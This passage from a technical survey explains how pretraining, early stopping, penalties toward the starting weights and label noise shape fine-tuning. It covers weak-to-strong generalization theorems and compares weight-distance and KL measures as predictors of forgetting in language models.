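s · q(2β/s), with s = |β_pre| + γ² and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

β_pre is the feature's coefficient after pretraining. When β is small compared with s, the cost is close to β²/s, which favors spreading the work over many features. When β is much larger than s, the cost is nearly proportional to |β|, so spreading saves little and the network tends to use few features.

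The balance between these depends on the size of the pretrained weights. The table gives the costs when the pretrained weights are multiplied by some factor before fine-tuning, for γ = 0.001 and pretrained features with β_pre = 1.

| Factor | One pretrained feature, β = 1 | Two pretrained features, β = 0.5 each | One new feature, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 27.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 27.0 |
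| 0.01 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 27.0 |

With the weights unchanged, the penalty for using a new feature is 29 times that for a pretrained one, and splitting a coefficient between two pretrained features reduces the penalty by 48%. With the weights scaled down to a tenth, the penalty for a new feature is still three times as large, but splitting the coefficient reduces the penalty by only 16%. In the scaled-down case, fine-tuning tends to use only a few of the pretrained features, which Lindsey and Lippl call nested feature selection. A Euclidean ball around w0 does not capture this in the linear approximation, because the penalty there is about β²/s for coefficients of any size, so splitting a coefficient between two equal features always halves it.

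In Lindsey and Lippl's simulations, networks with unscaled weights gained little or nothing from pretraining when the new task needed only a few of the 40 pretrained features. After scaling by 0.1 or 0.01, networks learned such tasks from fewer examples. The same pattern appeared in small nonlinear networks at intermediate scales. Lindsey and Lippl also pretrained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 98 categories of pictures and fine-tuned it to tell two others apart. Scaling the weights down before fine-tuning improved accuracy, and only the scaled networks showed signs of nested feature selection. Multiplying the weights by 0.1 moves them by 90% of their length before fine-tuning begins, so here a large move away from the pretrained weights helped.

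In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to other starting weights. They find a general tradeoff between relying on pretrained features and learning new ones, though networks whose earlier layers have smaller weights before pretraining can do some of both. In their model, the relative size of the layers' initial weights affects how fine-tuning changes the pretrained function, but not which function pretraining finds. Two pretrained models with identical outputs can therefore generalize differently after the same fine-tuning.

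### Do language models stay in the linear regime?

Malladi and colleagues tested for two signs of linear behavior. The linear approximation should reproduce the change in the network's output, and the kernel should stay roughly the same. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, regression with the fixed kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning, and eight of those consistently showed both signs. The thresholds were generous, since the linear approximation had to achieve only half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel's entries could change by up to 200% on average.

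The phrasing of the task made a large difference. For movie reviews, Malladi and colleagues added "It was" and a blank, and the model filled the blank with "great" or "terrible", much as it had filled in missing words during pretraining. On some tasks, the kernel scored 3 percentage points lower than fine-tuning with such phrasing and up to 16 points lower without it. On a task of sorting questions by type, where the added text was only a colon, the kernel scored 56% and fine-tuning 80% with 16 examples per class.

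The learning rate mattered too. On a news classification task, the kernel did well but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very low rate would have solved the task, but that they chose a higher one because they were searching for the most accurate setting. Their theory for Adam covers only the early part of training.

Tests on larger models are less direct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernel while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion weights each. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. The kernel grew or shrank overall, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. A change in size only speeds up or slows down training, so the behavior looks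 nearly linear. However, their theorem shows that a similarity of 0.99 still allows an error at each step of up to 14% of the initial kernel's size.

Cosine similarity also mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) found that the sum of a kernel's eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one in three language models, including LLaMA-3-8B. Such a kernel could change greatly in the directions with small eigenvalues, where early stopping restrains the weights most, while the similarity barely changed. Kowsher and Chen base their case for linearity on a mean weight drift below 0.011 in LLaMA-3-8B, which does not rule out a large total distance.

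In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the distance from w0 without assuming that the network is linear. For gradient descent on squared errors, the distance at time t is at most a constant times t. With an L2-SP penalty of strength α, it is at most the same constant times (1 − exp(−αt))/α, a factor that never exceeds 1/α. Stopping at time t without the penalty therefore gives the same upper limit as training for any length of time with a penalty of strength 1/t. This is weaker than the match in the quadratic model, because the actual distances may be well below the limit and may differ.

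They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA at several penalty strengths and compared each model with its linear counterpart. On movie reviews without a penalty, the weights moved 2.52 units, and the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54. Changing a prediction from 50% to 90% gives a divergence of 0.37. A penalty of 0.5 cut the distance to 0.70, but the divergence was 0.56. At the strongest penalty, 50, the distance was 0.29 and the divergence was 0.32. Keeping the weights near w0 therefore didn't make this model close to linear, except perhaps at the strongest penalty. On a grammar task, the divergence was lower, falling from 0.21 without a penalty to 0.11 at the strongest.

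Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, also differs from its linear version. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) reports that the weight changes learned for two tasks interfere much less when added together if they come from the linear version.

Reinforcement learning may stay closer to the linear regime. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained on problems with checkable answers, with a reward for each correct one. A linear approximation around the starting model often described the trained models well, and their features changed little. But the models improved mainly on problems they could already solve fairly often, and made little progress on hard ones. Training on hard problems expanded the range of problems they could solve the most, but after long training on them, the models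 began to fail at easier ones.

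## Proofs about learning from wrong labels

Stopping early protects a model from wrong labels only if the model learns the correct ones first. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved that models do this when the wrong labels are scattered, and that fitting the wrong labels requires moving far from the starting weights.

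The proof assumes that the inputs fall into K tight clusters. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. In each cluster, up to a fraction δ/8 of the examples have the label of another class. With two classes labeled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. A network with one hidden layer starts from random weights and trains on these labels with squared error.

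After a number of steps at most proportional to K, the network assigns the true label to every training example, including the mislabeled ones. By then it has moved a distance of order √K from its starting weights. Fitting even one wrong label requires the network to give outputs that differ by δ for the mislabeled input and a correctly labeled neighbor a small distance ε away. A network near its random starting point changes its output very little over so short a distance, so its weights must move at least about δ/ε. The proof assumes clusters so tight that δ/ε is at least of order K². With K = 100 clusters, and ignoring constants, the network moves 10 units to learn the correct labels and would have to move at least 10,000 to fit a wrong one.

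Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they gave half the training images random labels and stopped early, the network still classified nearly all of those images correctly. After 200 epochs it had fitted the random labels instead. In runs on 3,000 digits, the weights moved further when more labels were wrong. They point out that this is also a reason to penalize distance from the starting weights, which amounts to L2-SP with random weights in place of pretrained ones.

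The theorem requires most labels in every cluster to be correct, but a weak model's mistakes may be concentrated in some clusters. If the weak model gives every example in a cluster the same wrong label, the network will learn that label as early as any correct one.

### The order of learning

Whether early stopping removes a mistake depends on how fast the student learns the direction in which the mistake lies. In the quadratic model, gradient flow covers a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance along a direction with curvature λ. For a linear student trained on a teacher's labels, λ is the variance of the student's features along that direction, so the student copies the teacher faster in directions of higher variance.

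Suppose the truth has a coefficient of 1 in a direction with λ = 1, and the teacher's labels add an error of 0.5 in a direction with λ = 0.01. The teacher's squared coefficient error is then 0.25. A student that starts from zero has learned 99.3% of the truth by t = 5 but only 4.9% of the teacher's error, so its squared error is 0.0067² + 0.0244², or about 0.0006. By t = 500 it has also learned 99.3% of the teacher's error, and its squared error is almost as large as the teacher's.

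The result is different if the teacher's error lies in the same direction as the truth, so that the labels have a coefficient of 1.5 or 0.5 there:

| Stopping time | Error of 0.5 where λ = 0.01 | Error of +0.5 where λ = 1 | Error of −0.5 where λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.003 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 500 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Stopping at t = 5 no longer helps, whether the labels overstate or understate the coefficient. If they overstate it, the student reaches the correct value at t ≈ 1.1 and then moves past it to the wrong one, but that time can't be determined from the labels. If they understate it, the student is never more accurate than the teacher.

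A penalty toward the starting point also filters out the low-variance error, but less sharply. In the first case, the best L2 penalty has a strength of about 0.067. With it, the student fails to learn 6% of the truth and learns 13% of the teacher's error, for a squared error of 0.008, about 13 times that of the best stopped student. Stopping does better here because the truth lies entirely in a steep direction.

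### Students wider than their teachers

This example assumes that the teacher's error lies in a low-variance direction. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, prove that most of a teacher's error lies in such directions when the teacher's only weakness is its small size. They were looking for the simplest setting that reproduces Burns and colleagues' observation that strong language models outperformed the weak models that labeled their data.

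The teacher and student are two-layer networks. The first layer is random and fixed, so each of its units computes a random feature of the input. Training changes only the second layer. The teacher has few units and trains on unlimited correct labels until its second-layer weights are the best possible. The student has far more units, trains only on the teacher's labels, and starts with its second-layer weights at zero.

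Each of the teacher's features is a random mixture of all directions. When the teacher combines a few of these mixtures to approximate the truth, it also brings in small amounts of directions unrelated to it. The student has so many features that it effectively learns each direction separately, at a speed set by that direction's variance. If the variance drops sharply after the directions that matter, the student can stop after learning those directions and before learning the rest.

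Let L be the teacher's mean squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. In a linear version of the model, a few directions with variance 1 carry the whole signal and many others have much smaller variance. A student stopped at a suitable time then has an error of order L², apart from logarithmic factors. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the error is of order L^1.49. This exponent depends on Gaussian universality, the assumption that the features affect the error as Gaussian variables with the same variances would. Medvedev and colleagues also prove, without this assumption, that the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's approaches zero as the teacher grows. The PGR, the share of the performance gap that the student recovers, then approaches 1.

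In simulations with ReLU networks, the student had 16,384 units and the teachers had 16 to 256. The student's lowest error was about 1.18 · L^1.85, where L is the teacher's error, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 would give a student with an error of 0.017. In the linear version, the lowest error was about 1.12 · L^2.03. With much longer training, the student's error rose back to the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues chose each stopping time using the student's error against the truth, which a developer can't measure with only the teacher's labels.

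In these theorems, the teacher's and student's errors both shrink toward zero as the networks grow. In another theorem, the teacher's error L does not vanish, and the student's error is at most 100 · L². This bound guarantees that the student improves on the teacher only if the teacher's error is below 1%.

### A limit for students that start from zero

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no stopping time can do better than a quadratic improvement. The student's error is always at least

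¼ · (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾ · L²

If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.009. For teacher errors of 0.5 and 0.9, the minimums are 0.19 and 0.65, so a student cannot become accurate by learning from a teacher that is barely better than nothing. Even in a long chain of students, each learning from the one before, the error cannot fall below L²/4, where L is the first teacher's error.

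The limit can be explained geometrically by treating each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their predictions. A student that starts from zero never overshoots the teacher in any direction, so it lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The true function lies outside that ball, and the formula gives the squared distance from it to the ball's nearest point.

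The limit holds for any features, including pretrained ones, if the trained weights start from zero. It also holds for penalties that pull toward zero. It does not hold for a student that starts from pretrained weights in the layer it trains, or for one that is penalized for moving away from those weights. In a linear model, the diameter of the ball then runs from the pretrained model's predictions to the teacher's. If the two models' errors tend to have opposite signs, the truth lies inside the ball and the geometry no longer rules out a perfect student. In the extreme case that Medvedev and colleagues mention, the pretrained model is already better than the teacher before training on any labels, so the best stopping time may be zero.

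### Truths with several components

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. They again assume Gaussian universality and the accuracy of a random-matrix approximation, which closely matches their simulations. The error is the sum of a bias, which falls as the student learns the truth, and a variance, which rises as the student copies mistakes that stem from the teacher's particular random features. It is 1 at the start and equals the teacher's error after unlimited training, but it can be much lower than both in between.

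For inputs with d dimensions, the true function can be written as a sum of polynomial components of different degrees. The student learns the component of degree k after a training time of order d^(k+1), up to a logarithmic factor. A teacher with d^α units can learn only the components of degree below α.

Suppose the true function has degree 2 and the teacher has d³ units. The teacher's error is of order 1/d. A student that stops after learning degree 2 reaches an error of order 1/d², so ReLU students can attain the quadratic limit, and the exponent of 1.49 was too low. The student's error stays near 1 if it stops before learning degree 2, and returns to the teacher's level if it continues until it has learned degree 4. ReLU networks of this kind have no component of degree 3. Learning degree 4 takes about d² times as long as learning degree 2, so there is a wide window for stopping.

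When the truth has several components, there may be no single stopping time that is best for all of them. Oliveira and Paquette add a tiny degree-4 component to a degree-2 truth and give the teacher d⁵ units, enough to learn both. By the time the student has learned the small component, it has also copied the teacher's degree-4 mistakes about the large one, so the student's best error is of order L^(5/3) instead of L². They prove that stopping in the right window still improves the exponent for any mixture of components, as long as the teacher can learn all of them.

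If the teacher cannot learn part of the true function, the student can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops. For example, a teacher with d³ units misses a degree-4 component almost entirely, and the student has only the teacher's labels to learn from. Early stopping can still remove errors that the teacher's random features introduce.

### Beating the teacher without stopping

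Medvedev and colleagues, like Oliveira and Paquette, assume that the teacher labels an unlimited number of inputs, so in their proofs a student that trains long enough becomes a copy of the teacher. If the number of inputs is limited, many functions agree with the teacher on all of them, so a student can fit every label and still differ from the teacher on other inputs.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that such a student can beat its teacher even when both are the same kind of model, in this case linear models with p weights, trained until they fit their labels exactly. The student trains on m inputs labeled by the teacher. If m is at least p, it copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, it learns only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the span of those inputs. On average, this part keeps more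 of the teacher's weights along directions in which the inputs vary more. Training on few examples therefore has much the same filtering effect as stopping training early.

The best number of examples depends on how fast the variances fall off. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume the teacher learns from noisy labels and let the i-th largest variance be i^(−α). When α is between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher if m is any fixed fraction of p below 1. When α is between 2 and about 2.41, the student beats the teacher only if m exceeds a critical fraction of p. If all the variances are equal, the filter removes truth and error alike, and the student gains nothing.

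They also train students to convergence in the linear random-feature model that Medvedev and colleagues used, where limiting either the number of labels or the student's width can replace early stopping. When labels are the scarcer of the two, the student outperforms its teacher only within a bounded range of label counts, and too many labels are harmful. When width is scarcer, the student must exceed a certain width to outperform its teacher, and additional labels help.

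These students also start from zero or an equivalent. A fine-tuned linear model would instead keep its pretrained values in the directions that the m inputs don't cover.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student, a two-layer ReLU network, that learns its own features from a linear teacher's labels. Each input contains some noise and two signals, each of which is easy or hard. The hard signals appear with either sign, so the linear teacher can't use them. The teacher guesses on inputs with only hard signals but correctly labels inputs with one signal of each kind. The student can learn the hard signals from these correctly labeled inputs.

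Whether the student's training has to stop early depends on the amount of data. In a simulation where 30% of inputs had only hard signals, the teacher's accuracy was 85%. With 75 training examples, the student fitted the labels perfectly and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy. With 2,000, a student trained to convergence beat the teacher. With 20,000, the student reached nearly perfect accuracy early on and then lost accuracy as training continued.

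Oh and colleagues prove that, when data are scarce enough for the noise to dominate learning, the converged student succeeds above a threshold number of examples and fails below a similar threshold. For abundant data, they prove only that a student stopped early succeeds. They argue informally that the later decline occurs because, once the student fits the correct labels, those examples contribute little to the gradient and the wrong labels begin to dominate it. In a test on altered MNIST images, the student's advantage shrank from 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples to 0.7 with 2,500. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the spread between runs exceeded the advantage at every size above 1,000.

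*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves an even larger improvement. Overfitting is benign if a model fits all its labels, including wrong ones, and still predicts well. In the paper's setting, the teacher classifies barely better than chance. The student could imitate the teacher perfectly, and it trains until it fits all of the teacher's labels. As the number of those labels grows, the student goes from guessing to nearly perfect accuracy. In some cases, the same student would only guess if it trained on the smaller set of correct labels that the teacher learned from.

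This is compatible with the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved, because their limit concerns squared error, while classification depends only on the sign of the output. A student whose outputs are all one-tenth of their correct size has a squared error of 0.81 but still classifies every input correctly. Wu and Sahai also give the student better features than the teacher, with more variance in the direction that determines the label. When there are enough weak labels to make that direction stand out, the wrong labels do little damage.

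### When random labels do no harm

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) find an exact boundary between problems where stopping helps and problems where it doesn't. In their model, a fraction ε of the labels are random and the rest follow a linear rule. They train a kernel method, which learns like a linear model with fixed features, by gradient flow without a penalty until it fits every label.

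For large problems, the only property of the kernel that matters is the ratio of two strengths. The linear strength, μ₁, helps the student learn the rule. The nonlinear strength, μ⋆, lets it fit individual examples with little effect on its predictions elsewhere. Stopping early improves accuracy on new inputs if and only if

μ₁/μ⋆ > 1 / √( π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1 )

The right-hand side is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are. Stopping is therefore useful for a wider range of kernels when more of the labels are random. The number of examples does not affect the boundary, but it does affect how much stopping helps.

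Below the boundary, the student keeps improving until it has fitted every random label, but a different kernel would do better. At the boundary, a fully trained student is more accurate than a student using any other kernel in the family, no matter when that other student stops training. Above the boundary, the student does best if it stops early, but the benefit can be small. For one kernel, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

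Above the boundary, an explicit penalty is better than early stopping. With the right strength, ridge regression exactly reproduces the predictions of the best kernel, which no stopped run can do. This result is the reverse of the one in the example with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, because here the rule is equally likely to lie in any direction. Stark and Steinberger also found that the penalty is better in that case.

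Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. Shallow networks, and networks with fixed random features, became worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorized the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks were most accurate after they had fitted all the random labels, and stopping earlier brought no visible benefit. This also held with other optimizers, batch sizes and shares of random labels. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of automobiles, however, some of the deeper networks trained with squared error lost a little accuracy late in training.

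The kernel theory shows that such behavior is possible but does not explain how deep networks achieve it. The networks learned to classify the training examples according to their random labels, but their training loss was still above zero when the runs ended. They also started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning on noisy image labels starts from features that may already distinguish cats from dogs. A weak teacher that consistently mistakes one breed of dog for a cat also gives a network a pattern to learn, which random labels do not.

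## Parameter distance and behavioral distance

The proofs about early stopping mostly concern how far the weights move from their pretrained values w0, but people who stop early usually care about how the model behaves. A model's answers can change completely after a small move in the weights or stay the same after a large one. How well a limit on training protects behavior therefore depends on how closely parameter distance and behavioral distance are linked.

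### The measures

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where each output is one weight times its own input. Suppose fine-tuning changes the two weights by 0.3 and 0.4, and that the model's probability of answering "yes" to some yes/no question rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The usual measures then have these values:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | Sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.7 |
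| Euclidean distance | Square root of the sum of squared weight changes | 0.5 |
| Relative Euclidean distance | Euclidean distance divided by the length of w0 | 0.1, if w0 has length 5 |
| Spectral norm | Largest change in a layer's output for an input of length 1 | 0.4 |
| Forward KL | KL(pretrained‖fine-tuned) | 0.51 |
| Reverse KL | KL(fine-tuned‖pretrained) | 0.37 |
| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute changes in probability | 0.4 |
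| L2 distance between outputs | Square root of the sum of squared changes in probability | 0.57 |

The two KL divergences differ most when fine-tuning almost rules out an answer that the pretrained model often gave. Suppose the only answers are "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.999. Forward KL is then 2.76 nats, while reverse KL is only 0.69. As the probability of "no" falls further toward zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693.

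Researchers also measure the change in activations (the values a network computes in its inner layers), usually as an L1 or L2 distance. This measure lies between parameter distance and behavioral distance, because activations can change without changing the output.

The weight measures in the table can be computed without data, but every measure of outputs or activations depends on the inputs. A model fine-tuned on chemistry may answer chemistry questions very differently but write code exactly as before. A KL divergence therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the inputs came from the new task, older tasks or unrelated text.

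### From a weight change to a KL divergence

For small moves, a formula links the two kinds of distance. Let p(w, y) be the probability that a model with weights w gives to output y on some input, and let δ be a small change in the weights. Forward KL is the average of ln p(w0, y) − ln p(w0 + δ, y) over the outputs that the pretrained model would produce. Expanding the second logarithm around w0 gives

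KL ≈ −δ · E[g] − ½ · δᵀ E[H] δ

Here g is the list of slopes of ln p with respect to the weights, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and E is the average over the pretrained model's outputs. Because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, the average slope E[g] is zero. Differentiating that fact once more shows that −E[H] equals E[g gᵀ], which is the Fisher information F. This leaves

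KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ F δ

Reverse KL has the same approximation, so the order of the two models matters only for larger moves.

Suppose the Fisher information F is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another. Moving the first weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. Moving the second by the same amount produces only 0.00005 nats, and it would have to move by 10 to produce 0.5.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a 50% probability on a yes/no question. If increasing a weight raises the log-odds of "yes" by 20 times the increase, the weight has a Fisher value of 100, and increasing it by 0.1 raises the probability to 88%. If the log-odds rise by only a fifth of the increase, the Fisher value is 0.01, and the same change raises the probability to only 50.5%.

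The exact forward KL for the larger of those changes is 0.43, so the formula is somewhat off. It gives 0.60 for the change from 50% to 90% in the table, which is more than the KL divergence in either direction. It is nearly exact for a change from 50% to 60%.

The full Fisher matrix of a model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one value per weight. They estimate it by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability over a set of examples. The Fisher-weighted distance is the sum of each squared weight change times its Fisher value, and some penalties toward initialization use the same weighting. Unlike the other weight measures, this distance depends on data. If the Fisher values come from chemistry questions, the distance approximates the KL divergence on chemistry questions and may be a poor guide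 to the divergence on other inputs.

### Long moves with little effect

Some changes to a network's weights have no effect on its output, however large they are. For example, a ReLU unit between two weights, a and b, gives the output b · max(0, a·x). Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every x, so the KL divergence is zero on every input. Yet if both weights start at 1, they end at 10 and 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 9.04, which is more than six times the length of the original weight vector. The same rescaling works on whole layers, by multiplying all the weights into a ReLU layer by a positive factor and dividing all the weights out of it by the same factor.

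Rescaling also changes how much a later weight change affects the output. Raising b by 0.1 increases the output by 10% in the original network but doubles it in the rescaled one. The Euclidean distance between two models therefore depends partly on how pretraining happened to distribute scale between layers.

Plain gradient descent does not tend to drift in the rescaling direction, because the loss is flat in that direction and so the gradient has no component along it. Weight decay, Adam and random perturbations can all move weights in such directions.

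Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) found in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* that the relationship between the two distances also changes during ordinary training. They trained three image classifiers on 5,000 images, each classifier from a different random initialization, and compared the distances between their weights with the distances between their outputs on a held-out batch. The weights started far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs started nearly the same, followed almost the same path early in training, and separated only later.

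In another run, Benjamin and colleagues found that a weight change of a given size changed the outputs most in the early epochs. The ratio of output change to weight change then fell and settled around epoch 60, when the test error stopped improving. Distance from the starting weights rose together with the change in outputs, but the relationship changed during training. From one epoch to the next, weight change and output change were negatively correlated for most of training. These networks started from random weights, so a pretrained model may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, stopping early cuts off the part of training where a given weight change affects the outputs least.

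### Which distance predicts forgetting

The most thorough comparison of these measures is *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They wanted to know why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and rewards the correct ones, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, on math, chemistry questions and using software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and scores each one relative to the others, without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and tested them on six older benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. As accuracy on the new task rose, the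 models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their older abilities, while those trained by SFT lost them. The difference was greatest in math, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere. The researchers also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it in the same way on opening and closing drawers.

To compare many possible explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues needed a task on which they could train thousands of models. They built one, ParityMNIST, from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. A network sees a digit and answers with a digit, and for an even digit any even answer is correct. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 digit images and 500 clothing images from FashionMNIST, then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing images.

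Many networks can solve this task perfectly. Suppose the pretrained network spreads its answers for an even digit equally over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" might raise the probability of "0" to 96% and leave 1% for each of the others. Every answer still has the right parity, but the forward KL is about 2.1 nats. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer, so the reward doesn't favor "0".

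The runs covered 15 learning rates and two schedules, and included checkpoints saved partway through training, which gave about 500 models per method. For each measure, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
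| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Forward KL measured the change in output on digits, the new task, yet it predicted forgetting about clothing, the old task, better than any measure of the weights did. The Fisher-weighted measure did only moderately well, even though its Fisher matrix came from the old task, where the forgetting took place. One possible reason is that the weights moved too far for the local formula to hold.

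The same curve fitted models trained with reinforcement learning and with SFT on two different labelings, although the labelings led to different tradeoffs between learning and forgetting. Because some of the models came from unfinished runs, this fit suggests that stopping early reduces forgetting on this task by about as much as it reduces forward KL.

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed KL divergence deliberately, to test whether it matters or is only correlated with forgetting. For each image, they calculated the distribution of correct answers closest to the pretrained network's own. This distribution keeps the network's relative preferences among correct answers and gives incorrect answers zero probability. When even digits are correct, a network that gives 30% to "2", 20% to "4" and 50% to odd digits gets new labels that are "2" 60% of the time and "4" 40%. SFT on these labels caused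 less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the answers a model learns to give rather than from the training algorithm.

The quadratic fit to forward KL had an R² of 0.71 on the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining 29% of the variation to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy. They may be right, but that much variation leaves room for other causes. The comparison with weight measures comes only from the small network.

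Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theory of why reinforcement learning stays close. Sampling answers and keeping only the correct ones gives the distribution closest to the current model in reverse KL, among all distributions that are always correct. They prove that, for a well-behaved family of models, repeating this leads to the correct model nearest to the starting one. Neural networks do not generally form such a family, and the theorem concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting. The theory also does not explain why a change on new inputs should damage performance on old ones, a question they leave open.

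### Counting the weights that change

A competing explanation is that reinforcement learning changes only a minority of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically left at least 70% of the weights unchanged, a far higher share than SFT did.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the unchanged weights resulted from rounding. They had trained in bf16, which rounds away small updates. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and no longer had unchanged weights.

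A single update can be too small to change a weight's value in bf16. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and most single updates in reinforcement learning lie between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Near 0.01, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so even with a 32-bit copy of the weights, an update of 0.000001 would have to accumulate for about 30 steps before the rounded weight changed. Only 1.27% of the weights with a nonzero update differed between consecutive checkpoints saved in bf16.

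*The Path Not Taken* (2025) allows for the spacing of bf16 numbers and still finds that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. This fits the rounding explanation if reinforcement learning makes smaller updates. In that case, the number of changed weights partly reflects the size of the updates and is a poor measure of how much of the model was involved.

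### Later tests

*MixSD* (2026), which introduces a way of rewriting fine-tuning data to resemble a model's own output, supports the finding that weight distance alone predicts forgetting poorly. In the experiments, Qwen3 models of three sizes learned invented facts, invented arithmetic operations and answers to obscure questions. Forgetting was measured as the average drop in score on five benchmarks of math, coding and general knowledge.

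Besides squared Euclidean distance, *MIXSD* uses an alignment ratio, which is the average Fisher value along the update's direction divided by the average over all weights. For the two weights with Fisher values of 100 and 0.01, the ratio is about 2 if only the first moves, 0.0002 if only the second moves, and 1 if both move equally. The table lists each measure's correlation with forgetting, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

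| Model | Checkpoints | Squared distance | Alignment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

In individual runs, parameter distance can be a poor guide to lost performance. On the arithmetic task, SFT moved the 4B model a squared distance of 16.6 and lowered its score on the older benchmarks by 66 percentage points. Training the model to match the predictions it makes when given the answer moved it further, 23.6, but lowered that score by only 5 points.

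These results do not support the local KL formula, however. The formula depends on the squared distance times the alignment ratio, and that product is nearly the same for SFT (18.9) and the other method (17.5), even though their amounts of forgetting are very different. Across the 12 fully trained 4B models for which *MIXSD* gives both figures, the correlation between the product and forgetting is only about 0.06. The Fisher values came from the same benchmarks that measured forgetting, so mismatched inputs cannot explain this. Either the weights moved too far for the formula to hold, or the diagonal Fisher approximation leaves out too much. The ratio may predict forgetting well partly because SFT tends to have both a high ratio and a lot of forgetting, for reasons that may be unrelated.

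Two other studies cast doubt on KL divergence as a predictor. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained language models on synthetic news articles or biomedical documents and compared KL divergence on that training text with forgetting:

| Model | Training text | Instruction following | Math |
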